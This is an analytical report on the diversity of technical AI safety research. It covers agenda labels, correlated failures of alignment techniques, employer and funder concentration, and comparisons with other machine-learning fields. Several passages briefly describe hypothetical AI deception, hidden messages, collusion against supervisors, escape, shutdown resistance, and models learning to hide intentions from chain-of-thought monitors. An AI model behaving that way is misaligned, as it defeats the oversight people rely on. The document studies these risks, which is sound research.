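Even a perfect headcount would no longer measure effort well, because AI agents do a growing share of the research inside the large laboratories. Arb Research briefly acknowledged this in 2025, when it reported that safety teams are less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies and labelled the figure "Not counting the AIs".

AI systems were already taking over parts of safety research when that review came out. Transluce has built an agent that searches other companies' models for a behaviour the user specifies, and researchers at Anthropic have built agents that audit a model for hidden problems. One person with these tools can run many more tests than a team could by hand.

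AI agents probably don't raise every agenda's output by the same factor. If they did, each agenda's share of the work would stay the same, and headcounts would still measure concentration correctly. Two agendas with 20 people each count as two effective agendas. If AI agents triple the output of one and do nothing for the other, the first produces three quarters of the work, and the effective number falls to 1.6 even though the headcounts haven't changed.

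Automation could make the field either more or less concentrated, since it isn't obvious which agendas would benefit most. Red-teaming is easy to automate because a program can often check whether an attack has worked. Computers can also check mathematical proofs, which could help very small theory groups, but they can't check whether a definition of "agent" captures what matters.

Spending on computing power would be a useful second measure, since an agenda that relies on agents has to pay for them. The older reviews recorded some of this. In 2023, Leech estimated that OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 30 people and a promise of computing power worth roughly $100 million. A reader of the next edition recalled a complaint by Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, that the company hadn't kept the promise. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists three people on the learning-theoretic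 agenda and $123,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. Superalignment therefore had about ten times as many people, but its promised computing power was worth about 800 times the learning-theoretic agenda's announced funding. The 2025 edition doesn't collect funding figures, so it can't show whether such gaps have widened.

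## Do the agendas rest on different assumptions?

Two research agendas with different names, leaders and papers may still fail together if both depend on the same false belief about what advanced AI will be like. Counts of researchers and papers don't measure disparity, the part of diversity that concerns how different the agendas are from each other, so someone has to read the agendas and judge what each one assumes.

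### How hard will alignment be?

Arb Research made such judgements for its 2025 review, using a scheme from the researcher Richard Ngo. It gave most agendas a "target case", meaning how difficult a version of the alignment problem the agenda aims to help with. In the average case, which the review's key calls optimistic, a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, models can't easily deceive people at the first attempt, and dangerous abilities are harder to build than alignment. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, pretend to be aligned from the start, hide messages in ordinary-looking text and manipulate their own training. The pessimistic case covers everything in between.

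| Heading | Average | Pessimistic | Worst | Mixed or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 16 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| White-box safety | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety by construction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Make AI solve it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Multi-agent first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Evals | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| All agendas | 25 | 19 | 18 | 12 |

The 62 agendas with a single target case divide almost evenly among the three cases. By the concentration index, they are equivalent to 2.9 equal groups out of a maximum of 3, so the list as a whole doesn't depend on one view of how hard the problem is. The average-case agendas, which rest on the optimistic assumption, look bigger by other measures. These 25 agendas have 42% of the review's paper listings and include iterative alignment, the largest agenda by staff.

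Agendas with the same target case can rest on different assumptions. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that training does not produce a model with hidden goals of its own, and that training a model towards what people want also steers it away from what they don't want. Safeguards, such as filters that block harmful outputs, also target the average case, but they need neither assumption because they are meant to prevent harm even if the underlying model is unsafe.

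Arb Research also labelled agendas by method. In an engineering agenda, researchers adjust what a model produces, check the result and try again. A behavioural agenda studies how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and a cognitive agenda studies the algorithms inside it. Mathematical or philosophical work provides concepts for the others. The table covers the 54 agendas with an identifiable method. The review groups six of these under iterative alignment, and they share that group's label. The table omits the other 20 agendas, which include five of the nine theory agendas, so it understates mathematical and philosophical work.

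| Method | Agendas | Average | Pessimistic | Worst | Mixed or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering only | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive only | 13 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Behavioural only | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mathematical or philosophical only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two methods | 14 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| No identifiable method | 20 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Engineering is all or part of the method in 27 of the 54 agendas, and cognitive work in 23. Method and target case are closely related. Of the 16 pure engineering agendas, 14 target the average case and none targets the worst, while only two of the 13 purely cognitive agendas target the average case. Treating method and target case as separate kinds of diversity would therefore count much of the same difference twice.

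The reviewers guessed both labels and could easily have inferred an agenda's optimism from its method, which may explain part of this pattern. The labels also describe agendas, not the people who work on them. An optimist might work on control, which targets the worst case, as a precaution.

### Crowded and empty problems

The review's third label lists the core problems that an agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a list that David Dalrymple (known as davidad) published in 2023. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, gives the number of agendas for each problem.

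| Core problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Agents with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
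| Accepting correction (corrigibility) is unnatural for an agent with a goal | 6 |
| The transition to advanced AI should be fair and sane | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous abilities | 1 |
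| The plans needed may be too complex for people to check | 0 |
| No problem listed | 15 |

Many agendas address several problems, so the 59 labelled with at least one problem have 128 labels in total. The three most common problems account for 62% of the labels, and 51 of the 59 agendas address at least one of these three. The labels are as concentrated as they would be if spread evenly over 6.6 problems.

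Corrigibility is one of the neglected problems. An agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards, and this reason remains as the agent becomes more capable. Of the six agendas on the problem, four are theoretical and two are multi-agent. None comes from black-box safety, white-box safety or evals, the headings with most of the field's papers.

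The numbers are low partly because of how the agendas were labelled. No agenda has the label for plans too complex to check, though debate is meant to help people judge work they couldn't check unaided. The 15 agendas with no problem label include control and detectors for lies and deception, which clearly bear on whether an AI can fool its supervisors. Five of the others are evals, and a test of what a model can do may be valuable even if it doesn't solve any problem on the list.

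The list reflects one person's view of the field. Dalrymple wrote it to explain how he hoped to solve the problems, and his own agenda, guaranteed-safe AI, has five labels; no agenda has more. Someone who worried mainly about interactions between many AI systems would have written a different list, and other agendas would then look crowded or neglected.

Two agendas that address the same problem may rest on different assumptions. Debate and the extraction of hidden knowledge from models both aim to stop an AI from fooling its supervisors. Debate works only if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, while extraction works only if the model stores its knowledge in a form that researchers can read. Either could fail while the other succeeded, so asking when each technique would fail is more informative than asking which problem it addresses.

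### When protections fail together

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether seven techniques rest on different assumptions. The answer matters because many developers no longer expect any single technique to be enough. They rely on defence in depth, an idea from nuclear power and other dangerous industries, which means using several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. For example, Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), combines training that should make a model aligned with monitoring and access controls that limit the damage if it isn't.

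The benefit of having several layers of protection depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a company has three layers, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose half of each layer's risk comes from a shared cause. Models have a 5% chance of learning to deceive people early in training, which would defeat all three layers. Otherwise, each layer fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%. This is 50 times the risk with three independent layers and five times the risk with two.

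A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 5%. An unrelated layer that failed 30% of the time would cut it to 1.5%, even though it would fail three times as often as the others. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that it is often better to work on a technique that fails under different conditions than on one that fails less often.

Their seven techniques are RLHF and six others:

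- RLAIF, in which an AI model supplies the feedback by following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation.
- Debate.
- Representation engineering, which finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens it.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs and then trains those AIs on the combined result.
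- Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal for an AI without goals.

The table lists the seven conditions they consider and the techniques that each might defeat.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
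| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude against their supervisors | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave generally | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
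| Alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions. RLHF is vulnerable to five of them, and avoids the sixth, collusion, only because people give the feedback. If a company used all three methods, five conditions could still make all of them fail. Adding representation engineering would reduce these to two: early deception and dangerous generalisation.

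Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes but vary enough to make some combinations promising. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two have only one definite weakness in common. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice. A technique may also avoid a failure mode without addressing the underlying problem. Representation engineering doesn't rely on a second AI, so it isn't vulnerable to collusion, but it wouldn't necessarily catch two AIs that were colluding.

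They describe the analysis as exploratory, and some of its details are uncertain. Their table marks iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. In the text they also treat a jump in capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark. Based on the text, iterated amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two, and Scientist AI would have two instead of one. The overlap among RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation would not change.

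The analysis also leaves out evaluations, monitoring and control, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions to a layered defence because they work so differently. Their table shows which techniques might fail together, but they give no probabilities.

The overlap exists partly because of cost. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap because they fit the way companies already build language models, but most of their shared weaknesses also come from that process. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these weaknesses by departing from the process, but companies that adopted them would risk falling behind their competitors. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them.

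### Different aims under one name

Agendas can also differ in their goals. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment". Task reliability applies to a system's measurable behaviour, social judiciousness to a system in real use, and takeover avoidance to whatever a very advanced AI optimises for.

These aims assume different sources of harm. People who worry about a takeover fear a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. Much of the work on social harms is about systems that perform badly, such as by repeating the biases in their training data, but it also covers powerful people who use capable systems to manipulate others.

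The aims also differ in how much behaviour someone has to check. Task reliability requires a model to do a given job well, while the other two require it to avoid an open-ended range of bad effects. Models can improve on the first while getting worse on the others. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini made things up more often than its earlier GPT-4.5.

Some of the conflicts are between agendas within technical AI safety. A developer may train a model to stop writing down reasoning that looks bad. The model then appears better behaved, but it may have learned to hide its intentions instead of changing them. This would undermine chain of thought monitoring, which depends on the written reasoning being accurate. Work on one agenda can therefore make another less likely to succeed, which is a stronger difference than any that Arb Research's labels record.

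Jha and colleagues argue that people who disagree about alignment disagree about facts, against the objection that they merely have different values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they reason, so researchers who put other aims first must find one implausible. This is probably true of many critics, some of whom have called the risk "nonsense" or "ridiculously overblown". But it doesn't hold for everyone, because someone could take the risk seriously and still think that nobody can do useful work on it yet.

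Jha and colleagues point to Roytburg and Miller's analysis of citations in AI safety and AI ethics as evidence that the aims belong to separate communities. They use it to argue that conferences should have separate pools of reviewers for each kind of alignment. They acknowledge that citation patterns can show that two communities are insular, but not that their aims conflict.

The citation evidence concerns the boundary between safety and ethics, so it doesn't show that technical safety contains separate camps. If anything, a community that mainly cites itself is more likely to share assumptions. The three aims therefore add a lot of diversity if the field is defined broadly, but much less within the 74 agendas, most of which concern task reliability or takeover. The argument about the three aims also isn't fully independent of the review's labels, because Rory Svarc, one of the argument's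 three authors, works at Arb Research.

### The shared bet on language models

Agendas with different target cases, methods and problems share the assumption that the first dangerously capable AI will work much like current neural networks. The 56 agendas under black-box safety, white-box safety, evals and "Make AI solve it" mostly study or adjust such networks, especially language models. If that AI works very differently, much of this research could lose its value at the same time.

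The usual reply is that researchers study language models because that is where the progress has been. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a web summary of Google DeepMind's safety plan, says the plan assumes the current approach to AI development will continue, with more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms. As evidence, it cites a smooth mathematical relationship between these inputs and AI performance, and notes that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. DeepMind therefore wants safety methods that developers could apply at any point, rather than ones that depend on a future theory.

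On this view, the shared dependence is a reasonable response to evidence, and groupthink isn't needed to explain it. Researchers can also test their ideas on today's language models, but not on architectures that don't exist.

Some researchers do expect other architectures. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, has in mind a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. It would combine a learned model of the world with one component that chooses actions and another that judges them. A group working on what it calls "high-actuation spaces" argues that interpretability researchers assume today's hardware and mathematics, and that their tools for reading and steering a model's internal activity would not transfer to later AI that ran on, say, chips that imitate neurons. The group wants to describe a system's goals in a way that doesn't depend on what the system is made of,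 and hopes to use category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, to show that such descriptions are valid. According to Arb Research, the two agendas have at most 15 full-time staff between them.

Evidence from past progress supports putting most researchers on language models, but their agendas could still fail together if a different architecture replaces those models. How many people should work on alternatives depends on how likely that change is and how much current work would still apply afterward. The labels and failure modes don't measure either of these.

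Two agendas that both use language models today may differ a good deal in how much they depend on them. Debate needs only systems that can argue, and control treats a model as untrustworthy however it works inside, so both would probably survive a switch to another kind of AI better than some other techniques. A probe that detects deception in the internal activity of one kind of network, for example, would probably need rebuilding for another.

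## How many employers and funders stand behind the agendas?

Two agendas with nothing technical in common can still stop at the same time if they depend on the same employer or funder. Employers and funders need separate counts because a dozen independent non-profits may all rely on one donor.

### Employers

The 2025 headcount of 604 technical safety staff covers 66 active employers and relies on guesses about the size of each team. The largest employer is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, METR (a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do) has 31, Google DeepMind and Apart Research have 30 each, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, has 29. These six employ 35% of the staff.

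Staff are not especially concentrated in a few employers. By the concentration index, the spread of the 604 people is equivalent to an even split among 31 employers, but among only 5.3 research categories. Many separate organisations therefore do similar kinds of work. About 130 of the staff belong to university groups, most of which have ten people or fewer.

Individual categories depend on far fewer employers than the field as a whole. The AI Security Institute employs half of the evaluations staff, so a budget cut by one government could remove them all. METR and Apollo Research employ the other half. Anthropic and Goodfire together employ 57% of the interpretability staff, though this figure is exaggerated because everyone at Anthropic is counted in that category.

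The biggest uncertainty is the size of the company teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have 90 people in the headcount, or 15%. If their safety teams are twice as large, their share is 26% and the effective number of employers falls from 31 to 24. Arb Research gives 500 as the minimum number of post-training staff. Adding these to the original headcount, split equally among the four companies, raises their share to 53% and cuts the effective number to 13. If the headcount instead misses 302 academics who work in separate groups of five, the effective number rises from 31 to about 62.

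### What the companies publish

A company with a large safety staff could still pursue many different ideas. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tested this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one of 11 categories. They included papers that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, provided the paper appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there.

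| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

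The first category includes RLHF and debate. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and a model organism is a model that researchers build with a bad trait so they can study it. The spread of the 80 papers across categories is equivalent to having 4.2 categories of equal size, and the two largest categories contain 63% of the papers.

Even interpretability, the second-largest category, depends a lot on one employer. Anthropic produced at least 12 of the category's papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's history and values more than commercial incentives. If so, a change of leadership at Anthropic could shrink the category even if interpretability remained just as promising.

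The counts are rough. The first version of the study missed relevant papers because of an error in the code, and the corrected version still excludes anything the companies kept private. Robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because publishing a defence can help attackers get round it. The search also missed several DeepMind papers on how AI systems cooperate, for example because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, checked the papers in his own area and concluded in a comment on Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024) that the data were probably fairly noisy.

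The companies' papers are also a small part of the field's output. A commenter in *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, another copy of that discussion, said they would not be surprised if more than 90 papers on unlearning alone had come from outside the companies. Another commenter replied that counting papers was not a good way to compare company research with outside research, but thought that outside research as a whole looked competitive.

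### What companies have reason to study

Because so much company research is private, Delaney and colleagues also asked which topics would give companies a better reputation, help them comply with regulation, or make their products more useful. RLHF offers all three benefits, since it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to break the law and much more helpful. Debate falls in the same category but needs years of further research, so they expected companies to prefer RLHF.

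They identified three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect the incentives to improve much:

- Model organisms could alarm the public, and a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own kind of product may be easier to sue for negligence later.
- Multi-agent safety concerns accidents that emerge from several companies' systems, so it may be unclear whom to blame.
- Safety by design, which includes agent foundations and mathematical guarantees, is slow, speculative work that would do little to improve current products.

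They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. The study appears to have no later edition, but Arb Research's 2025 list can be used to partly check this prediction. The earlier study found no company papers on control, but by 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all contributing to that research. Most work on safety by design still happens outside the companies. Arb Research lists no company as a funder of any of the 12 agendas under theory and safety by construction.

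The expectation about multi-agent safety looks weaker, since Arb Research names DeepMind or OpenAI as a funder of five of the six multi-agent agendas. Some of this funding may not be new, because the 2024 search missed work that DeepMind was already doing.

A topic that many companies study can still need other employers. Companies have good reasons to study safety evaluations, but they also have a reason to design tests that their own models will pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because the tester may want to be hired again. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support evaluations however much companies spend on them. An agenda count would treat a company's test and a government's test as the same line of work, even though the government's test can catch faults that the company had a reason not to test for.

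### Who pays for each agenda

Arb Research lists funders for most agendas. The table sorts the 74 agendas by whether that list names Coefficient Giving (under its old or new name), a large AI company, both or neither. Phrases such as "most of the industry" count as naming a company.

| Heading | Coefficient Giving, no company | Company, no Coefficient Giving | Both | Neither | No funding line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
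| Black-box safety | 5 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| White-box safety | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety by construction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Make AI solve it | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Theory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Multi-agent first | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evals | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| All agendas | 11 | 26 | 15 | 10 | 12 |

Of the 62 agendas with a funding line, 52 list Coefficient Giving, a company or both. Coefficient Giving appears in 26 and companies in 41. Google or Google DeepMind appears in 21 agendas, Anthropic in 18, British government bodies in 13 and OpenAI in eight.

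Twelve agendas have no funding line, so Coefficient Giving could support anywhere from 35% of all agendas, if it funds none of the 12, to 51%, if it funds all of them. Seven of the 12 are theory agendas, so the list has the least funding information on the work that differs most from the mainstream. Control also has no funding line, although three large companies employ people who work on it.

The existing funder lines mix different kinds of support. Arb Research often lists Anthropic because the company pays its own employees, whereas Coefficient Giving makes grants to other organisations. METR and Apollo Research appear as funders of one agenda mainly because their staff do the research. The lines don't give amounts, so a count of funders treats a single small grant the same as a team of 50. Coefficient Giving also supported the review itself, which may have made its grants easier for Arb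 Research to notice.

Some money also passes through an intermediary. Arb Research lists FAR.AI, a research non-profit, but not Coefficient Giving, among the funders of tests for AI deception. But according to the *Grantmaking* page on FAR.AI's website, a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy pays for FAR.AI's grant programme. A list of funders can therefore look more varied than the sources of the money.

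### How concentrated is the money?

One philanthropic funder gives far more than the others. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated comparison of donors, has these figures for four of them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
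| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Coefficient Giving gave 82% of these four funders' total in 2025 and is expected to give 59% in 2026. By the concentration index, the four were equivalent to 1.5 funders of equal size in 2025 and would be equivalent to 2.4 in 2026. The figures include AI safety work that isn't technical, and some money may appear in two rows.

Coefficient Giving's own figures are similar. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

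The largest funder's share is therefore falling while its absolute influence grows. Some of the newer money is not independent of the companies, since the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on Good Ventures, the foundation that long supplied most of its money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from other donors that year across all its causes, over twice as much as before. But having more donors doesn't necessarily add independent judgements if the same staff advise them all.

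Few people decide which AI safety work gets funded. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 70 full-time staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation. These 85 people expect to give away $1.6 billion in 2026.

### Funding meant to widen the mix

A large funder can deliberately pay for variety. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications in 21 areas of technical safety, and the organisation expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and researchers new to safety could apply. In interpretability, Open Philanthropy tried to draw people away from a crowded method by asking for ways to find the features inside a model that went beyond sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding.

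Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, four of which involve attacking models or testing their defences. It set a "high bar" for three others and encouraged applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. These three were new model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning a superintelligence.

Those are the areas most likely to produce an agenda unlike the existing ones. Open Philanthropy wrote that many current techniques would probably break down once AI became much more capable than people, and that it was far from confident that any existing technique would hold up. It also acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. A high bar favours ideas like those the evaluators already understand, though it may be sensible when proposals are hard to judge.

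A call for proposals shows what a funder wants, but the grants that follow can have a different mix. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports one later grant of $412,500 over two years to a team led by the two Canadian professors, for work on making AI agents safer. The university doesn't connect the grant to the call, and a single grant isn't enough to show whether the $40 million widened the field.

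Governments have made larger investments in unusual approaches. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to AI with mathematical safety guarantees (Delaney et al., 2024), considerably more than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas together. Arb Research also lists ARIA as a funder of Scientist AI, the learning-theoretic agenda, and an agenda on fitting AI into human practices and institutions. The guaranteed-safe agenda has only five outputs in the 2025 list, so a paper count can miss a large investment, especially one that pays for tools or engineering.

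The AI Security Institute employs its own staff and supports outside research, and its Alignment Project appears among the year's outputs on control. The institute is the only named funder of "asymptotic guarantees", research aimed at proving that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. It also helps to fund the three-person learning-theoretic agenda.

### Who trains the newcomers

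Training programmes can change the mix of research faster than grants to established groups can, because the field is growing fast. If headcount kept growing at its fitted rate of 21% a year, 44% of the field after three years would have joined since 2025, even if nobody left. The subjects these newcomers learned first would affect the balance almost as much as all the choices made by the people who joined before them.

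Suppose half of the field works on language models. If a training system sends 80% of newcomers into language models, that share grows to 63% after three years, even if nobody changes jobs.

The headcount doesn't show whether existing training programmes make the field more or less diverse. It counts 20 people at MATS, one of the best-known programmes, but doesn't record what MATS trainees study. An annual count of trainees by research track would give one of the earliest signs of a change in the field, since a new researcher's first papers and first job come later.

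Access to some funding also depends on connections. FAR.AI lacks the capacity to assess open applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, though it plans to open public calls. Relying on nominations saves time and probably improves the average proposal, but it also makes it harder for someone with no connections to the field to introduce an unfamiliar idea.

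### Does concentrated funding narrow the field?

Concentrated funding could make research less diverse because many projects would depend on the same people's judgement. If one funder supports a third or more of the agendas, researchers have a reason to propose what its staff already like, and an organisation that looks independent may avoid work that would put its next grant at risk. Open Philanthropy has admitted a bias towards familiar areas, so this concern is not just theoretical. A mistaken belief among a few dozen grantmakers could affect hundreds of projects, even if every project had a different employer.

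The opposing argument is that companies would leave large gaps if nobody else paid. Delaney and colleagues want outside funders to back different research from the companies, so that the field as a whole is diversified. The funding lines suggest that this happens to some extent. Coefficient Giving appears in 11 agendas that list no company, including guaranteed-safe AI, Scientist AI and the learning-theoretic agenda. A large funder can also afford to lose money on a project that is unlikely to succeed, which a small donor with only one or two grants to make might avoid.

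If Coefficient Giving stopped funding this research, only two agendas would lose all their listed funders. These are emergent misalignment, the study of how training a model on one narrow bad task can make it misbehave generally, and model psychopathology, the study of odd behaviour in language models. If the large companies all stopped, nine agendas would lose all their listed funders, including safeguards, chain of thought monitoring and both forms of iterative alignment.

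By that test, the field depends more on the companies than on its largest philanthropist. But the companies would probably continue much of this work because it improves their products. Small agendas outside the companies don't have that commercial protection, and when a second funder is listed, its grant may be too small to keep a team together.

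## Is AI safety less diverse than other parts of machine learning?

No published study appears to compare AI safety with other subfields of machine learning using the same measure of diversity. Critics who call safety research unusually uniform therefore have no baseline to compare it with. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI research as a whole, studies of the datasets and papers researchers rely on, and studies comparing safety with AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

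### Has AI research as a whole become narrower?

In the 2010s deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, overtook older approaches to AI. Klinger and colleagues wanted to know whether this success had a downside. They give the example of the combustion engine, which was hard to replace once it had beaten steam and electric designs for cars, even after its damage to the climate became clear. Critics of AI safety have a similar worry about the rush into mechanistic interpretability.

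The study covers AI papers posted to arXiv up to August 2020. Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly rose, but levelled off earlier.

Klinger and colleagues link the rise in subject diversity to the spread of deep learning into many settings. Computer vision, language, security and robotics all gained share, while topics tied to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, lost it. A measure based on subjects can therefore rise while a field narrows toward one dominant method. The same could happen in safety if researchers applied one technique, such as sparse coding, to more and more questions.

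About 60% of the papers date from after 2018, so the topic model might have picked up recent themes better than old ones. To test this, Klinger and colleagues drew 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020 and fitted new topic models to this balanced set. Diversity again rose in the mid-2010s and then levelled off, and in some versions it declined at the end. They describe their results as broadly consistent with a narrowing, but the evidence that diversity stopped rising is much stronger than the evidence that it fell. They also rescaled each series to make the measures comparable, so the results show when diversity changed but not by how much.

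### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to papers with none, using equal-sized samples from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on all three measures, under all three settings tried for each measure.

They then estimated how diverse research was between 2018 and 2020 at each of 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much each one published. All 12 of their estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling diversity put companies below other organisations, but only three are more than twice their standard error. The gap between company and university research is therefore clearer for the two groups as a whole than for a typical company and a typical university.

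The organisations with the least diverse research for their size included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. The four universities were also among those that wrote the most papers with companies. Smaller universities may therefore do more than famous ones to sustain research on unusual topics.

The companies concentrated on subjects close to their business, such as recommending products, placing advertisements and making graphics chips run faster. Academics did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics. Company papers also had about twice as many citations on average (26 against 14), and the gap was roughly the same after adjusting for year, topic and the number of institutions involved. A group with a narrow focus could make the whole field less diverse if other researchers cite it heavily,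 even if it doesn't publish most of the papers, but Klinger and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

Diversity within individual organisations generally held steady or rose slightly over those three years, but a field can still stagnate if its organisations all expand into the same new topics. If every safety institute added control and evaluations to its interpretability work, the field would become less diverse even though each institute had become more so.

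### The language-model years

This study's data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on later papers, but two studies from 2026 cover the later period in other ways.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures diversity as the average distance between pairs of papers, based on the mix of terms in each, without sorting papers into categories. In physics and mathematics, this average hardly changed after 2022. The paper describes computer science as coalescing around newer areas such as deep learning and generative AI, which fits the halt that Klinger and colleagues found.

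Much of the apparent sharp drop in diversity in the health and life sciences after 2022 came from the format of the papers rather than their subjects. When the analysis excluded 105 stock phrases, the trend was much closer to the steady trends in physics and mathematics. Standard wording could easily make safety research look less diverse than it is too, since two papers that test attacks on language models will share a lot of it even if the attacks have little in common.

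The other study, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), does compare subfields on common measures. It uses 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Its five subfields are general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. Safety is not among them, but the study gives an idea of how much subfields differ.

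For each subfield, they ranked papers by citations and fitted a curve to the counts. A steeper curve means that citations are more concentrated in a few papers. Core machine learning had the steepest curve, with an average exponent of about 1.2, and web search had the flattest, at about 0.9. On the fitted curves, the tenth most cited paper would have about 6% as many citations as the first in core machine learning, and about 13% in web search. Neighbouring subfields can therefore differ by a factor of two on this simple measure of concentration. If someone calculated the same figure for safety, it would have to fall well outside this range to support the claim that safety is unusual.

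Li and colleagues also drew maps that place papers with similar text close together. In the map for 2000–2009 the five subfields formed separate patches, but by 2020–2024 they had merged into one mass with a dense centre. This looks like a loss of disparity, and would be consistent with the subfields all adopting the same kinds of neural network. But reducing the text of thousands of papers to two dimensions can distort the distances between them, so the maps are weaker evidence than the citation counts.

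### A few datasets and a few famous papers

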